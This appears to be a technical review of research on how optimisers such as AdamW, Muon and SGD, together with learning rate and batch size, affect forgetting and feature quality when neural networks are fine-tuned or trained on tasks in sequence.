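| Old activation $x$ | AdamW-like update | Muon-like update |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 4.5 |
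| (0.71, 0.71) | 8 | 4.5 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 4.5 |

The AdamW-like update does slightly less damage to the sparse activation in the first row and much more to the dense one in the second. Both results agree with the matching rule. But the update does not disturb the activation in the third row at all, even though it is just as dense as the second. If the two dense activations are equally common, the average damage is 4, the same as in the sparse case. Sparsity alone therefore does not determine which optimiser forgets less. The alignment assumption excludes cases like the third row, but experiments are needed to show whether real fine-tuning updates satisfy it.

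The theorem is also narrower than the rule. It shows that matching $\alpha$ gives the least forgetting, up to a constant factor, among optimisers with $\beta \le 2$, which include Muon but not AdamW. It therefore supports choosing AdamW over Muon for an AdamW model, but does not establish that Muon is the better choice for a Muon model.

The theorem also doesn't cover SGD, because SGD limits $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F$, which is not in this family. In the example, an SGD update with the same benefit would do damage of only 3.6 in the first row, so the theory doesn't explain SGD's heavy forgetting. Peng and colleagues found that new gradients concentrate in directions to which the old task is sensitive. This may explain the forgetting, because SGD follows the gradient directly, while AdamW and Muon spread the update more evenly.

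### Muon in both stages

If each model is best fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it, the useful comparison is between AdamW in both stages and Muon in both. In the GPT-2 experiments, the Muon model's loss before fine-tuning was 0.036 lower than the AdamW model's on web text and 0.25 to 0.31 lower on the three new tasks. After fine-tuning, Muon had a much better frontier on instructions and a slightly better one on code, but a slightly worse one on mathematics. Most of its initial advantage on the reasoning tasks had disappeared.

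Liu and colleagues suspect that models trained with Muon memorise examples before learning the patterns in them, which would do the most harm when fine-tuning on small datasets. To test this, they trained models on 40 million tokens of web text after shuffling the tokens in about half of the passages. A model can reproduce a shuffled passage only by memorising it. The table shows the percentage of next tokens that each model predicted exactly in passages from its training data.

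| Optimiser | Intact text | Shuffled text | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 88.9 | 65.0 | 1.14 |
| AdamW | 90.1 | 55.8 | 1.44 |
| SGD | 93.4 | 32.9 | 2.31 |

Muon reached the lowest loss and memorised more shuffled text than the other optimisers, but it did worst on intact text. This fits the suspicion, although the models were trained from random weights and tested on passages they had already seen, so the experiment does not show how well a fine-tuned model solves new mathematics problems.

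### More pretraining data reverses the order

The amount of pretraining may explain the mixed result better. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* compares the two optimisers across nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. The models had 30 to 600 million weights and trained on 150 million to 154 billion tokens. Each then trained on 20 million tokens of instructions, music, school mathematics (GSM8K), or mathematics questions from internet forums (StackMathQA).

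Muon had the lower pretraining loss at every budget. It also had the better frontier after fine-tuning when there was little pretraining, but AdamW overtook it with enough pretraining. For the model with 60 million weights on StackMathQA, Muon was ahead at 2.4 billion tokens and AdamW at 4.8 billion. The table gives the smallest pretraining budget at which AdamW was ahead, in tokens per weight, with total tokens in billions in brackets.

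| Weights | Instructions | GSM8K | Music | StackMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 (4.8) | 80 (2.4) | 640 (19.2) | 320 (9.6) |
| 60 million | 80 (4.8) | 80 (4.8) | 80 (4.8) | 80 (4.8) |
| 100 million | 80 (8) | 40 (4) | 80 (8) | 40 (4) |
| 300 million | 40 (12) | 10 (3) | 40 (12) | 20 (6) |
| 600 million | 20 (12) | 5 (3) | 10 (6) | 10 (6) |

The researchers emphasise that larger models reach the crossover at fewer tokens per weight. The total token counts, in brackets, do not fall steadily with model size, and for instructions they rise. Most are between about 3 and 12 billion tokens at every model size. Each value is approximate because the token budgets tested were a factor of two apart, and the lowest ratio tested was 5 tokens per weight. Developers usually train on far more tokens than this. OLMo-1B, for example, was trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight.

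These numbers also fit the earlier GPT-2 results. That model was trained on 8 billion tokens, or about 65 per weight. At the closest size in the table, 100 million weights, AdamW overtakes Muon at 80 tokens per weight on instructions and at 40 on both mathematics sets. At 65 tokens per weight, Muon should therefore still lead on instructions but trail on mathematics, as Liu and colleagues found. The two studies used different pretraining text and fine-tuning data, so the agreement may be partly luck.

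The reversal remained when the researchers also included models pretrained at higher learning rates and kept whichever gave the best frontier, so choosing base models by their lowest pretraining loss did not cause it. Replay and EWC, which penalises changes to important weights, reduced forgetting and sometimes delayed the crossover, in two cases from 80 to 320 tokens per weight. AdamW was still ahead at large budgets, except in one case, with EWC at the largest budget on StackMathQA.

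### Does matching help a Muon model?

The same paper tests the matching rule on GSM8K, using models with 60 million weights. On models pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with AdamW beat fine-tuning with Muon at every budget. On models pretrained with Muon, the two frontiers were close and neither optimiser was consistently better.

The rule holds well for models pretrained with AdamW but poorly for those pretrained with Muon, and the theorem covers only the AdamW case. Liu and colleagues did find an advantage for Muon on their Muon model, but at a single pretraining budget. Both studies support using AdamW on an AdamW model, while both optimisers are worth trying on a Muon model.

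The comparison also shows that Muon's heavier forgetting originates in the first training stage. From 19.2 billion tokens onward, the model trained with AdamW at both stages outperformed the model first trained with Muon, whichever optimiser was used to fine-tune the Muon model.

Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, tried to make Muon's models less fragile. They continued pretraining the language models GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M from their released weights with 15 optimisers, including versions of Muon designed to find flat minima. On GPT-2, the two versions that computed an extra gradient at each step reduced forgetting in later fine-tuning the most. However, they took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long per epoch as ordinary Muon, and the resulting models predicted text slightly worse.

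This is weak evidence about matching, because both models were first released before Muon existed, so the Muon versions started from weights trained with another optimiser. They were then trained further on only about 400 million tokens. However, the result agrees with the benefit of sharpness-aware pretraining under AdamW.

In a side experiment, Geetika and colleagues measured fragility without a new task. They rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to shrink a model, and recorded the rise in perplexity. For GPT-2, perplexity rose by 4.0 per cent after training with Muon, 3.6 per cent with AdamW and 4.5 per cent with SGD. For Pythia, the rises were 11.0, 11.1 and 14.5 per cent, respectively. SGD gave the most fragile model in both cases, while the order of Muon and AdamW depended on the model.

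### Why more data favours AdamW

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* explains the reversal by how securely a model ranks the correct token first, measured by the margin-to-spread ratio. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The ratio is the correct token's logit minus the average wrong logit, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong logits. If the correct logit is 10 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 4. With a standard deviation of 4, the ratio is 2, and a small disturbance is more likely to give a wrong token the highest logit.

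The researchers analyse this ratio in a linear associative memory, a single matrix $W$ that stores facts as pairs of random vectors. Given a key $u_i$, the memory scores each candidate value $v_j$ as

$$s_{ij}=v_j^\top W u_i$$

and should give the highest score to the value that belongs to the key. With $N$ facts and vectors of dimension $d$, the data budget is $\gamma=N/d$. They compare Muon with gradient descent (SGD on the whole dataset) after one step from zero.

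When both steps are scaled to the same overall size, gradient descent has the larger margin because it puts more of its step into the strongest directions, while Muon gives every direction the same strength. For large $\gamma$, gradient descent's margin is about 1.18 ($3\pi/8$) times Muon's. But gradient descent also spreads the wrong scores more widely, by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+2/\gamma}$. This factor is 1.73 at $\gamma=1$, which outweighs the larger margin, but only 1.02 at $\gamma=64$. The two effects cancel near $\gamma=5$, where the ratios also crossed in the simulation. The same trend appeared after 10,000 steps.

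In the language models, too, Muon had the higher margin-to-spread ratio at small budgets and AdamW had the higher ratio at large ones. But the theorem covers gradient descent, not AdamW. The researchers also simulated AdamW's first step, which moves every weight by the same amount, but its ratio was still 7 per cent below Muon's at the largest budget tested. The theory therefore reproduces the trend but does not show that AdamW overtakes Muon.

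In another experiment, they added random noise to the weights of pretrained models, in 36 combinations of model size and budget. AdamW models withstood more noise in every combination, by a median factor of 1.4, even at the small budgets where Muon had the higher ratio. Muon's early lead after fine-tuning may therefore come mostly from its lower pretraining loss rather than greater robustness. Muon's extra fragility grew with the budget until it outweighed the advantage of that lower loss.

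### SGD in reinforcement learning

The heavy forgetting under SGD occurred in supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies given answers. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, compared plain SGD with AdamW in this kind of training, mostly using GRPO. The table gives average test scores and the share of weights that changed, both in per cent, with AdamW first and SGD second.

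| Model and training task | Test score | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 69.5 / 70.0 | 8.7 / 0.01 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 58.2 / 56.8 | 8.9 / 0.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 42.7 / 51.0 | 8.0 / 0.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, tasks of rising difficulty | 64.5 / 63.0 | 13.3 / 0.16 |

SGD matched AdamW on mathematics and clearly beat it on programming. Some of the mathematics tests have only 30 questions, so small differences in the averages mean little. The comparison may also favour SGD slightly, because Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for AdamW in every experiment but tried five rates for SGD on Qwen3-8B before settling on 0.1 for most runs.

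SGD's success in reinforcement learning has been linked to two differences from supervised fine-tuning. AdamW's divisors varied 22 times as much across weights in supervised fine-tuning as in reinforcement learning, so separate step sizes had less variation to correct in reinforcement learning. Momentum was also less useful there, because the cosine similarity between the current gradient and the accumulated average was close to zero, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning.

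The tiny share of changed weights depends partly on rounding. The models use a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so changes much smaller than that are lost to rounding. AdamW enlarges the updates of weights with small gradients, so more of these updates are big enough to change the stored values. RMSProp, which rescales updates in the same way, also changed over 13 per cent of the weights, while SGD with momentum changed as few as plain SGD did.

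Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure forgetting, and the number of changed weights is a poor substitute. Suppose SGD changes 800,000 of 8 billion weights by 0.001 each, and AdamW changes 700 million by 0.00003 each. The squared distances from the starting weights are 0.8 and 0.63, so the SGD model has moved slightly further despite having far fewer changed weights. SGD's changes also lay in fewer directions, which could increase forgetting if the old abilities depend on those directions. Training both models to the same reward and then testing them on old abilities would show which optimiser causes less forgetting in this setting.

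## What the settings do to learned features

Accuracy and loss depend on both a network's features and its output layer, so most of the comparisons so far do not show which of the two a setting has changed. Of the three settings, the learning rate has the best-studied effect on features. A high rate can make a network learn new features, while a low rate can leave it recombining the ones it already has.

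### Lazy and rich training

The smallest network with a feature has two weights. The first, $v$, turns the input into a feature $vx$, and the second, $u$, turns the feature into the output:

$$f(x)=u\,v\,x$$

If the network must output 1 for an input of 1, training has to bring the product $uv$ to 1. Very small gradient steps keep $v^2-u^2$ constant, so the starting weights determine where training ends. From $v=10$ and $u=0$, training ends at about $v=10.0005$ and $u=0.1$. This is called the lazy regime, because the feature barely changes and the output weight only rescales it. In the rich regime, the feature changes substantially. For example, if both weights start at 0.1, both end at 1, which makes the feature ten times as strong.

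With several features, the regime also affects which of them the network uses. Suppose the network has two inputs, each with its own pair of weights, and one training example with inputs 2 and 1 and a target of 2. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the products of the weights in each pair, every solution with $2\beta_1+\beta_2=2$ fits the example perfectly. Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2020 that large starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, here (0.8, 0.4), and tiny ones lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, here (1, 0). The second solution, from the rich regime, is sparse because it uses only one of the two inputs.

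### Why large SGD steps favour sparse features

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) argues that a high learning rate can move a network from the lazy regime to the rich one. At a high rate, the weights jump between the sides of a valley, and the training loss stays fairly high until the rate falls. Meanwhile, the network still fits individual examples badly, so their gradients remain large and noisy. This noise shrinks the features the task does not need.

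The two-weight network shows how. If $g$ is the gradient of the current example's loss with respect to the product $uv$, one SGD step is

$$u\leftarrow u-\eta g\,v,\qquad v\leftarrow v-\eta g\,u$$

Suppose an unneeded feature has $u=1$ and $v=0$, and two examples push it in opposite directions, with $\eta g=0.5$ and then $-0.5$. The first step gives $u=1$ and $v=-0.5$, and the second gives $u=0.75$ and $v=0$. The two pushes cancel, but $u$ has lost a quarter of its size. In general, such a pair of steps multiplies both weights by $1-(\eta g)^2$. At a tenth of the learning rate this factor is 0.9975, so ten pairs of steps remove only 2.5 per cent. If the task needs the feature, the average gradient restores it.

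Smaller batches should have a similar effect to higher learning rates, because the analysis depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$. Noise matters as well as step size, since full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution in the experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues.

They tested the idea on DenseNet image classifiers, using SGD with a batch size of 256. For each image they counted the share of units that were active, treating strongly correlated units as one. Near the output, this share was typically 50 to 60 per cent after training with small steps and 10 to 20 per cent with large ones. Test error on CIFAR-100 was 60 per cent with small steps and 35 per cent with large ones. Training longer at the high learning rate before lowering it made the features sparser and reduced the error. In ResNets, small steps left the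 early and middle layers very close to their random starting weights, as happens in lazy training.

In a smaller test, networks that spent longer at a high learning rate did better on new data, even though every schedule led to the same training loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparse features cause the better accuracy. They varied the learning rate schedule but not the batch size, and trained each network on one task, so they did not measure forgetting.

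Later work supports part of this account. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) cites evidence that some networks need a high learning rate to learn units that respond only above a threshold, which also makes their solutions sparser. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links high rates to less reliance on misleading features and networks that are easier to compress. The optimiser can also affect sparsity, since layer inputs were sparser under AdamW than under Muon.

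*Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that a high learning rate does not always favour sparsity. It analyses the multi-feature version of the two-weight network, mainly under full-batch gradient descent. Each step multiplies the difference $u^2-v^2$ by $1-(\eta g)^2$, as if training had started from smaller weights. But the gradient $g$ differs between features. If $\eta g$ is 0.5 for one feature and 0.1 for another, the factors are 0.75 and 0.99. The features that the task needs often have the largest gradients, so their effective starting weights shrink most. This biases training against those features relative to the others and can push it towards a denser solution.

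A second effect, called drift, depends on the direction of the gradients and can strengthen or offset the first. It builds up while a gradient keeps its sign and largely cancels once the weights bounce back and forth at the edge of stability. In one small regression problem, a learning rate of 0.3 gave a sparser solution than a rate of 0.4, and only the higher rate reached the edge of stability.

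### Richer learning and forgetting

In sequential training, an earlier task may need a feature that the current task does not. The noise that removes useless features can then erase old knowledge, as it did in the diagonal network of Rofin and colleagues.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* tests this conflict in image networks with a number, $\gamma_0$, that controls how rich the training is. The network's output is divided by a quantity proportional to $\gamma_0$, so when $\gamma_0$ is low, small weight changes are enough to fit a task. Dividing the two-weight network's output by $\gamma$ has the same effect. If the feature weight $v$ starts at 1 and $u$ starts at 0, $v$ must rise to 1.27 to fit the task when $\gamma=1$, but only to 1.005 when $\gamma=0.1$.

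The main experiment trained ResNets with plain SGD on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes. It measured feature change by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations by their patterns of similarity between images. Forgetting was measured as the relative fall in accuracy, so a drop from 40 to 30 per cent counts as more forgetting (25 per cent) than a drop from 100 to 80 per cent (20 per cent).

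When the networks learned all ten classes together, richer training always gave a lower error. When they learned the tasks in sequence, feature change and forgetting both stayed low while $\gamma_0$ was small, then rose steeply. Richer training also improved learning of each new task, but most of this gain came at values of $\gamma_0$ below the steep rise in forgetting. Final average accuracy was therefore highest at an intermediate $\gamma_0$ of about 0.1, in both narrow and wide networks.

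Wider networks forgot less, but only below the point where forgetting began to rise sharply. This may explain why some earlier studies found that width reduces forgetting while others found that the benefit disappears with longer training. With PyTorch's standard settings, a wider network trains more lazily, meaning its features change less, but longer training gives them more time to change.

Similar tasks allow richer training. In a version of Permuted MNIST that shuffled only part of each image, features changed less when the tasks had more pixels in common, and forgetting rose only at a higher $\gamma_0$. On TinyImageNet, an intermediate value was best for tasks of two classes, but the richest setting was best for tasks of 40. With so many classes, forgetting even fell again at high values, because the first task had produced features that later tasks could reuse with little change. (Tasks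 with more classes also had more training images, so similarity may not be the only reason.)

The experiments do not isolate the effect of the learning rate, because it was proportional to $\gamma_0^2$ and so was 100 times as high at $\gamma_0=1$ as at 0.1. This scaling keeps the output changing at a similar speed across values of $\gamma_0$, but the researchers suspect that it makes the rate too high in the rich regime and could cause the steep rise in forgetting. The ResNet experiments all used plain SGD and a batch size of 128.

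### Testing old features with linear probes

A network's features can still separate the classes of an old task after its output layer has stopped reading them correctly. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, therefore measured forgetting with linear probes. A linear probe is a new output layer that researchers train on the old task's data while the rest of the network stays fixed. If $P_a$ is the probe's test accuracy just after the old task and $P_b$ the accuracy of a fresh probe after later training, then

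$$\text{representation forgetting}=P_a-P_b$$

In one test, a ResNet learned half the classes of CIFAR-10 and then the other half. Its accuracy on the first half fell from about 85 to 64 per cent, while the probe's accuracy fell only from 85.8 to 80.1. Probe accuracy fell mostly in the last layers and rose slightly in the earliest ones. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the linear networks it analyses, a single gradient step shifts the features in a direction that depends on the targets, and this shift is larger at higher learning rates and in deeper layers.

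A longer sequence divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks. The table shows accuracy on the first task in per cent.

| Network and method | After task 1 | After task 10 | Probe after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, no protection | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Wider ResNet18, no protection | 83.3 | 21.2 | 70.5 |
| ResNet18 with replay | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

Replay raised the final accuracy by 40.5 points but the probe's accuracy by only 11.2. Much of its benefit therefore came from keeping the output layer matched to the features. The probe also showed a benefit of width that barely appeared in ordinary accuracy, which agrees with the idea that wider networks with standard settings train more lazily.

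Probes can overstate how much a network has retained, because they are trained on the old data. In the CIFAR-10 test, a probe on the first block of layers scored about 64 per cent on five classes, where guessing would score 20 per cent. Early features are probably useful for almost any image task, so a fairer baseline than guessing would be a probe on a network that had never trained on the old task.

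The same test shows that a large measured drift in features does not necessarily mean that information has been lost. In the last block, CKA between the features before and after the second task was only 0.22, where 1 means no change in the pattern of similarities, yet the probe lost less than six points. A large mean principal angle does not prove a loss of information either. In these experiments, Davari and colleagues compared network sizes, training losses and methods for reducing forgetting, but not learning rates, batch sizes or optimisers.

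### Lost features and hidden ones

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, looked at individual features instead of overall accuracy. They trained ResNet18 on sequences of two or ten image tasks. After each task they trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations to extract features, such as one for penguins or one for brown, furry objects. They then checked whether these features still responded to the old images after later training.

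Many features seemed to disappear, most of all with unprotected fine-tuning and with EWC. To find out whether they were really gone, Filus and colleagues fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \mathbb E_x\,\lVert W h_{\text{new}}(x)+b-h_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The map recovered a large share of the missing features. It also restored most of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the original activations, without retraining them. A small nonlinear network did no better than the map, so the recoverable part of the change was mostly linear.

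Recovery was close to complete only with Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains the network to keep its earlier outputs on the new data. Without protection against forgetting, the map recovered less as more tasks followed. Some features the map could not restore were still partly predictable from the new activations. Filus and colleagues found no features that had become completely unpredictable, but that is a very strict definition of loss, and a barely predictable feature may be useless.

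The map also requires old images and the old network's activations, so it can help diagnose forgetting but is not an easy way to repair it. The study compared methods for reducing forgetting and did not test the effect of optimiser, learning rate or batch size. Its "SGD" condition means training without any of these methods, and it varied batch size only for the autoencoder.

### Fast changes in behaviour, slow changes in features

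Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate and found that it affects behaviour and features differently. Besides their bilingual model, they trained a model with 12.6 million weights on sequences from an artificial grammar. The grammar produced each 16-token sequence by expanding one symbol through four levels of rules. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, but fine-tuning used only three of them.

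The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share fell from about half to nearly zero. To test its features, Luo and colleagues replaced an allowed expansion in the input with a deleted one of the same meaning and compared the activations. The activations stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more steps. The model could also still use deleted expansions earlier in a sequence to predict what came next. Both the similarity and this ability declined only much later.

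They repeated the fine-tuning at learning rates of $3\times10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$. The number of steps before behaviour changed was proportional to $1/\eta$, and the number before the features deteriorated was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Dividing the learning rate by 10 therefore means that behaviour takes 10 times as many steps to change, and the features take 100 times as many to deteriorate.

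Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how Adam's steps add up. A consistent gradient changes the behaviour, while accumulated noise slowly damages the features. In $t$ steps, a weight moves about $\eta t$ if the steps keep their sign, but typically only $\eta\sqrt t$ if the signs are random. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a weight needs 100 steps in one direction to move 0.01, or about 10,000 random steps. At $10^{-5}$, it needs 1,000 steps in one direction or about 1,000,000 random ones.

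Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the loss stopped penalising a wrong token once its score was far below the highest one. The model then stopped suppressing the deleted expansions beyond that point, but its features deteriorated as quickly as before. In the second, pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the damage, while strong weight decay made it happen sooner. Neither changed how quickly the behaviour disappeared.

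This scaling gives another reason why low learning rates preserve more at equal new-task performance. A run at a tenth of the rate needs about ten times as many steps to produce the same consistent movement, and its random movement is then $0.1\times\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, times as large. The consistent movement stays the same, which fits Marek and colleagues' finding that lowering the rate further eventually stops reducing forgetting.

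How long the features survive also affects relearning. In one run, Luo and colleagues switched training back to the full grammar at different points. When they switched back before the features had deteriorated, the model relearned the deleted expansions at the three higher levels faster than a new network learned them. Once the features were gone, it was faster only at the top level.

The grammar experiment removed rules without adding new ones, so a task that requires new features could overwrite old features sooner. The bilingual results also held for English and Turkish, but in code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the two stages separated clearly only in limited cases.

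Luo and colleagues did not compare batch sizes or optimisers, but their explanation suggests how each would affect learned features. The noise in Adam's steps hardly depends on the batch size, so the features should last for a similar number of steps whatever the batch size. Small batches would then do more damage over a fixed number of epochs, because training with them takes more steps. With plain SGD, a larger batch would also reduce the noise in each step, so it should protect the features even when the number of steps is the same.

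## The claim that the settings which forget least give the best features

A low learning rate protects old features but slows the learning of new ones. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless reported in 2022 that a large learning rate, small batches and plain SGD gave both the least forgetting and the best features. Their paper mainly argues that forgetting and representation quality are largely unrelated, and it makes this claim in only a few sentences of the appendix.

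### How they measured representation quality

Good features should make a new task easier to learn, so Zhang and colleagues tested each network on tasks it had never trained on. If $M$ is the network, $T$ a new task, $D$ a set of training examples from it and $D'$ a set of test examples, representation quality is

$$P_{\text{rep}}(M)=\mathbb E_{T}\,\mathbb E_{D,D'}\big[\text{accuracy of }M\text{ on }D'\text{ after fine-tuning on }D\big]$$

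The experiment used TinyImageNet, with its 200 classes divided into 20 tasks of ten. A ResNet-56, an image network with 56 layers, learned 18 of the tasks in turn at half the usual width. The other two served as the new tasks. Representation quality was the average accuracy of copies of the network fine-tuned on 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 images. For example, accuracies of 35, 42, 50, 58, 65 and 72 per cent would give a representation quality of 53.7.

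The number of images doubles each time because accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. The lines for different networks were nearly parallel, so a network that transferred better from 50 images generally also transferred better from 1,600.

Every fine-tuning run used Adam with the same schedule, regardless of which optimiser had trained the network before. This treats all networks equally, but that schedule may suit some starting weights better than others.

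### What the agreement rests on

The best features came from plain SGD with a fixed learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 16 and at most 20 epochs per task. Zhang and colleagues plotted representation quality for different learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers, but they did not plot forgetting for the same runs. In one passage they say that these settings also reduced forgetting most, but they give no figures. In another they note that the result agrees with what Mirzadeh and colleagues observed, and conclude that the same settings are best for both features and forgetting. The published evidence therefore combines new measurements of features with older measurements of forgetting from other networks and tasks.

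The older measurements only partly support the claim. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test Adam, and their recipe included dropout, which is not among the settings Zhang and colleagues list.

The recipe with the best features keeps the learning rate constant, like naive SGD in the 2020 experiments and unlike Stable SGD. On the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, naive SGD used batches of 10 and a learning rate of 0.01 with momentum. If the momentum was the usual 0.9, this is roughly equivalent to plain SGD at 0.1. Forgetting was 31 points with naive SGD and 8 with Stable SGD. The comparison with the recipe is rough because those networks trained for only one epoch per task, but it gives little reason to expect low forgetting from a constant rate of 0.1.

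The recipe left a lot of forgetting, much of which replay could repair. Other settings may have caused even more, but without their figures nobody can check how the settings rank by forgetting.

The batch-size comparison also holds the number of epochs fixed, so small batches may have produced better features only because the network received more updates.

Another result in the paper suggests that the good settings helped by improving learning in general, not by reducing forgetting. Zhang and colleagues compared sequential training with training on all the tasks together, where old data never disappears. Changing the optimisation settings could alter representation quality considerably, but the gap between the two kinds of training stayed roughly the same. If the settings had helped mainly by preventing forgetting, sequential training should have gained more, narrowing the gap.

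### Lowering the rate from task to task

Stable SGD lowers the learning rate after every task, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether this also improves features. They multiplied the rate by a constant $c$ at the start of each new task, so that task $t$ trained at

$$\eta_t=\eta_1\,c^{\,t-1}$$

With $\eta_1=0.1$ and $c=0.85$, the learning rate would fall to about 0.006 by the eighteenth task. The decay was meant to consolidate the features by following large early steps with smaller ones. No value of $c$ below 1 improved on a constant rate.

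The two recipes differ most clearly over the falling learning rate. A falling rate helps retention because later tasks change the weights less. But the features in these experiments kept improving as the network saw more tasks, and small steps limit how much each later task can add. If $c$ were zero, the network would stop changing after the first task, so it would forget nothing, but it would have learned its features from ten classes of images instead of 180.

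An even simpler counterexample is a learning rate of zero throughout training, because the network forgets nothing but keeps its random initial features. The claim therefore cannot hold for all learning rates. It could still hold within a narrower range, especially if a high rate early in training produces both better features and flatter minima, as high pretraining rates seem to do in language models.

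The test showed only that a falling learning rate does not improve features, not that it harms them. A mild decay might preserve more performance on old tasks without harming the features, but checking this would require measuring forgetting in the same runs.

### Why the paper calls them separate issues

Zhang and colleagues base their main argument on a comparison of methods, not settings. The table gives results after 18 TinyImageNet tasks. GDumb stores a sample of old examples and trains on it at the end. Adapters are Zhang and colleagues' own method.

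| Method | Average accuracy | Representation quality |
|---|---|---|
| SGD alone | 39.9 | 58.6 |
| EWC (online version) | 33.5 | 58.6 |
| A-GEM, 1,000 examples | 46.2 | 59.1 |
| GDumb, 2,000 examples | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| Replay, 2,000 examples | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Adapters | 45.5 | 61.0 |
| Adapters and GDumb, 2,000 examples | 59.8 | 61.2 |

Replay raised average accuracy by 20.2 points but representation quality by only 1.1. Adapters raised accuracy by 5.6 points and representation quality by 2.4.

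This is compatible with the claim about settings. The learning rate affects every update in every layer, so changing it can alter both retention and features. Adding a few old images mostly realigns the output layer with existing features. Retention and feature quality can therefore rise together when the learning rate changes and still diverge widely when different methods are compared.

The methods that kept more old accuracy usually had slightly better features too, so "largely separate" describes the size of the effects better than their order. Across SGD alone and the eight versions of existing methods in the full table, the rank correlation between average accuracy and representation quality works out at 0.90, where 1 means exactly the same order. Including adapters lowers it to 0.75. However, many of the differences between methods are only a few tenths of a point, averaged over three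 runs.

On a set of artificial regression tasks, the correlation is about −0.48. HAT had the worst features of the methods tested on these tasks but the second-best performance on old tasks. It uses masks to assign units to tasks, then blocks changes to those units. This protects earlier tasks but also stops later tasks from improving the features learned on them.

Adapters are meant to avoid this problem. They give each unit a gate that is either open or closed. All gates start open on a new task, and training closes the gates of units the task does not need. A unit with a closed gate receives no gradient, so its weights do not change, but the gate can reopen and the unit can improve when a later task needs it.

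The artificial tasks alternated between two sets of underlying features, which the researchers knew exactly. Without adapters, the network's units moved towards the true features when a task used them and away again when the next task did not. Their similarity to the true features stopped rising at about 0.8. The gates prevented this drift, and with adapters the similarity approached 1. Forgetting features therefore limited representation quality in this experiment, even though forgetting measured by average accuracy was a poor indicator of that quality.

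### Representation quality as a ceiling

Zhang and colleagues also argue that representation quality sets an upper limit on average accuracy. Let $M_l$ be the network after $l$ tasks, $A_l$ its average accuracy on all of them, and $a_{l,l}$ its accuracy on the latest. Averaged over random task sequences,

$$\mathbb E[A_l]\le\mathbb E[a_{l,l}]=\mathbb E[P_{\text{rep}}(M_{l-1})]\le\mathbb E[P_{\text{rep}}(M_l)]$$

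The left inequality requires that a network does at least as well on the task it has just learned as on earlier ones. The equality holds because learning the latest task is itself fine-tuning on a new task. The right inequality requires that features do not get worse, on average, as the network learns more tasks. All the tasks must also come from the same distribution.

These assumptions are reasonable for random splits of one dataset, but the measured values sometimes violate the limit. Replay with 2,000 examples had an average accuracy of 60.1, above its representation quality of 59.7. The theory assumes that fine-tuning on new tasks uses as much data as the original training, whereas the practical measure averages over much smaller samples.

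Even if the ceiling were exact, the settings with the best features would not necessarily forget least. One setting could have a ceiling of 62 and an average accuracy of 35, while another had a ceiling of 60 and an average accuracy of 58. Both accuracies are below their ceilings, but the setting with better features performs far worse on old tasks.

Better features directly improve accuracy on the latest task, but this has little effect on the average across many tasks. With 18 tasks, a gain of 2.4 points on the latest one raises average accuracy by 0.13 points. Accuracy on the other 17 depends mainly on what the network retains.

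### How much feature forgetting costs

A network's features can improve steadily even as it loses most of what each task taught it. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, make this objection to the idea that representations barely forget. They trained networks on 19 five-class tasks from MiniImageNet, another collection of photographs, kept a twentieth task to test transfer, and measured features with linear probes.

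Instead of the absolute drop in accuracy, they calculated how much of the gain from a task later disappeared. If accuracy on a task is $b$ just before the network trains on it, $p$ just afterwards and $q$ after further tasks, relative forgetting is

$$\frac{p-q}{p-b}$$

Hess and colleagues found that, except on the first few tasks, features lost about as large a share of their gain from training on a task as the network's outputs did. For example, suppose a probe of the features scores 70 per cent before the network trains on a task, 85 per cent just afterwards and 71 per cent at the end, while the network's own output scores 20, 90 and 25 per cent. The probe loses only 14 points and the output loses 65, but each loss is about 93 per cent of the gain.

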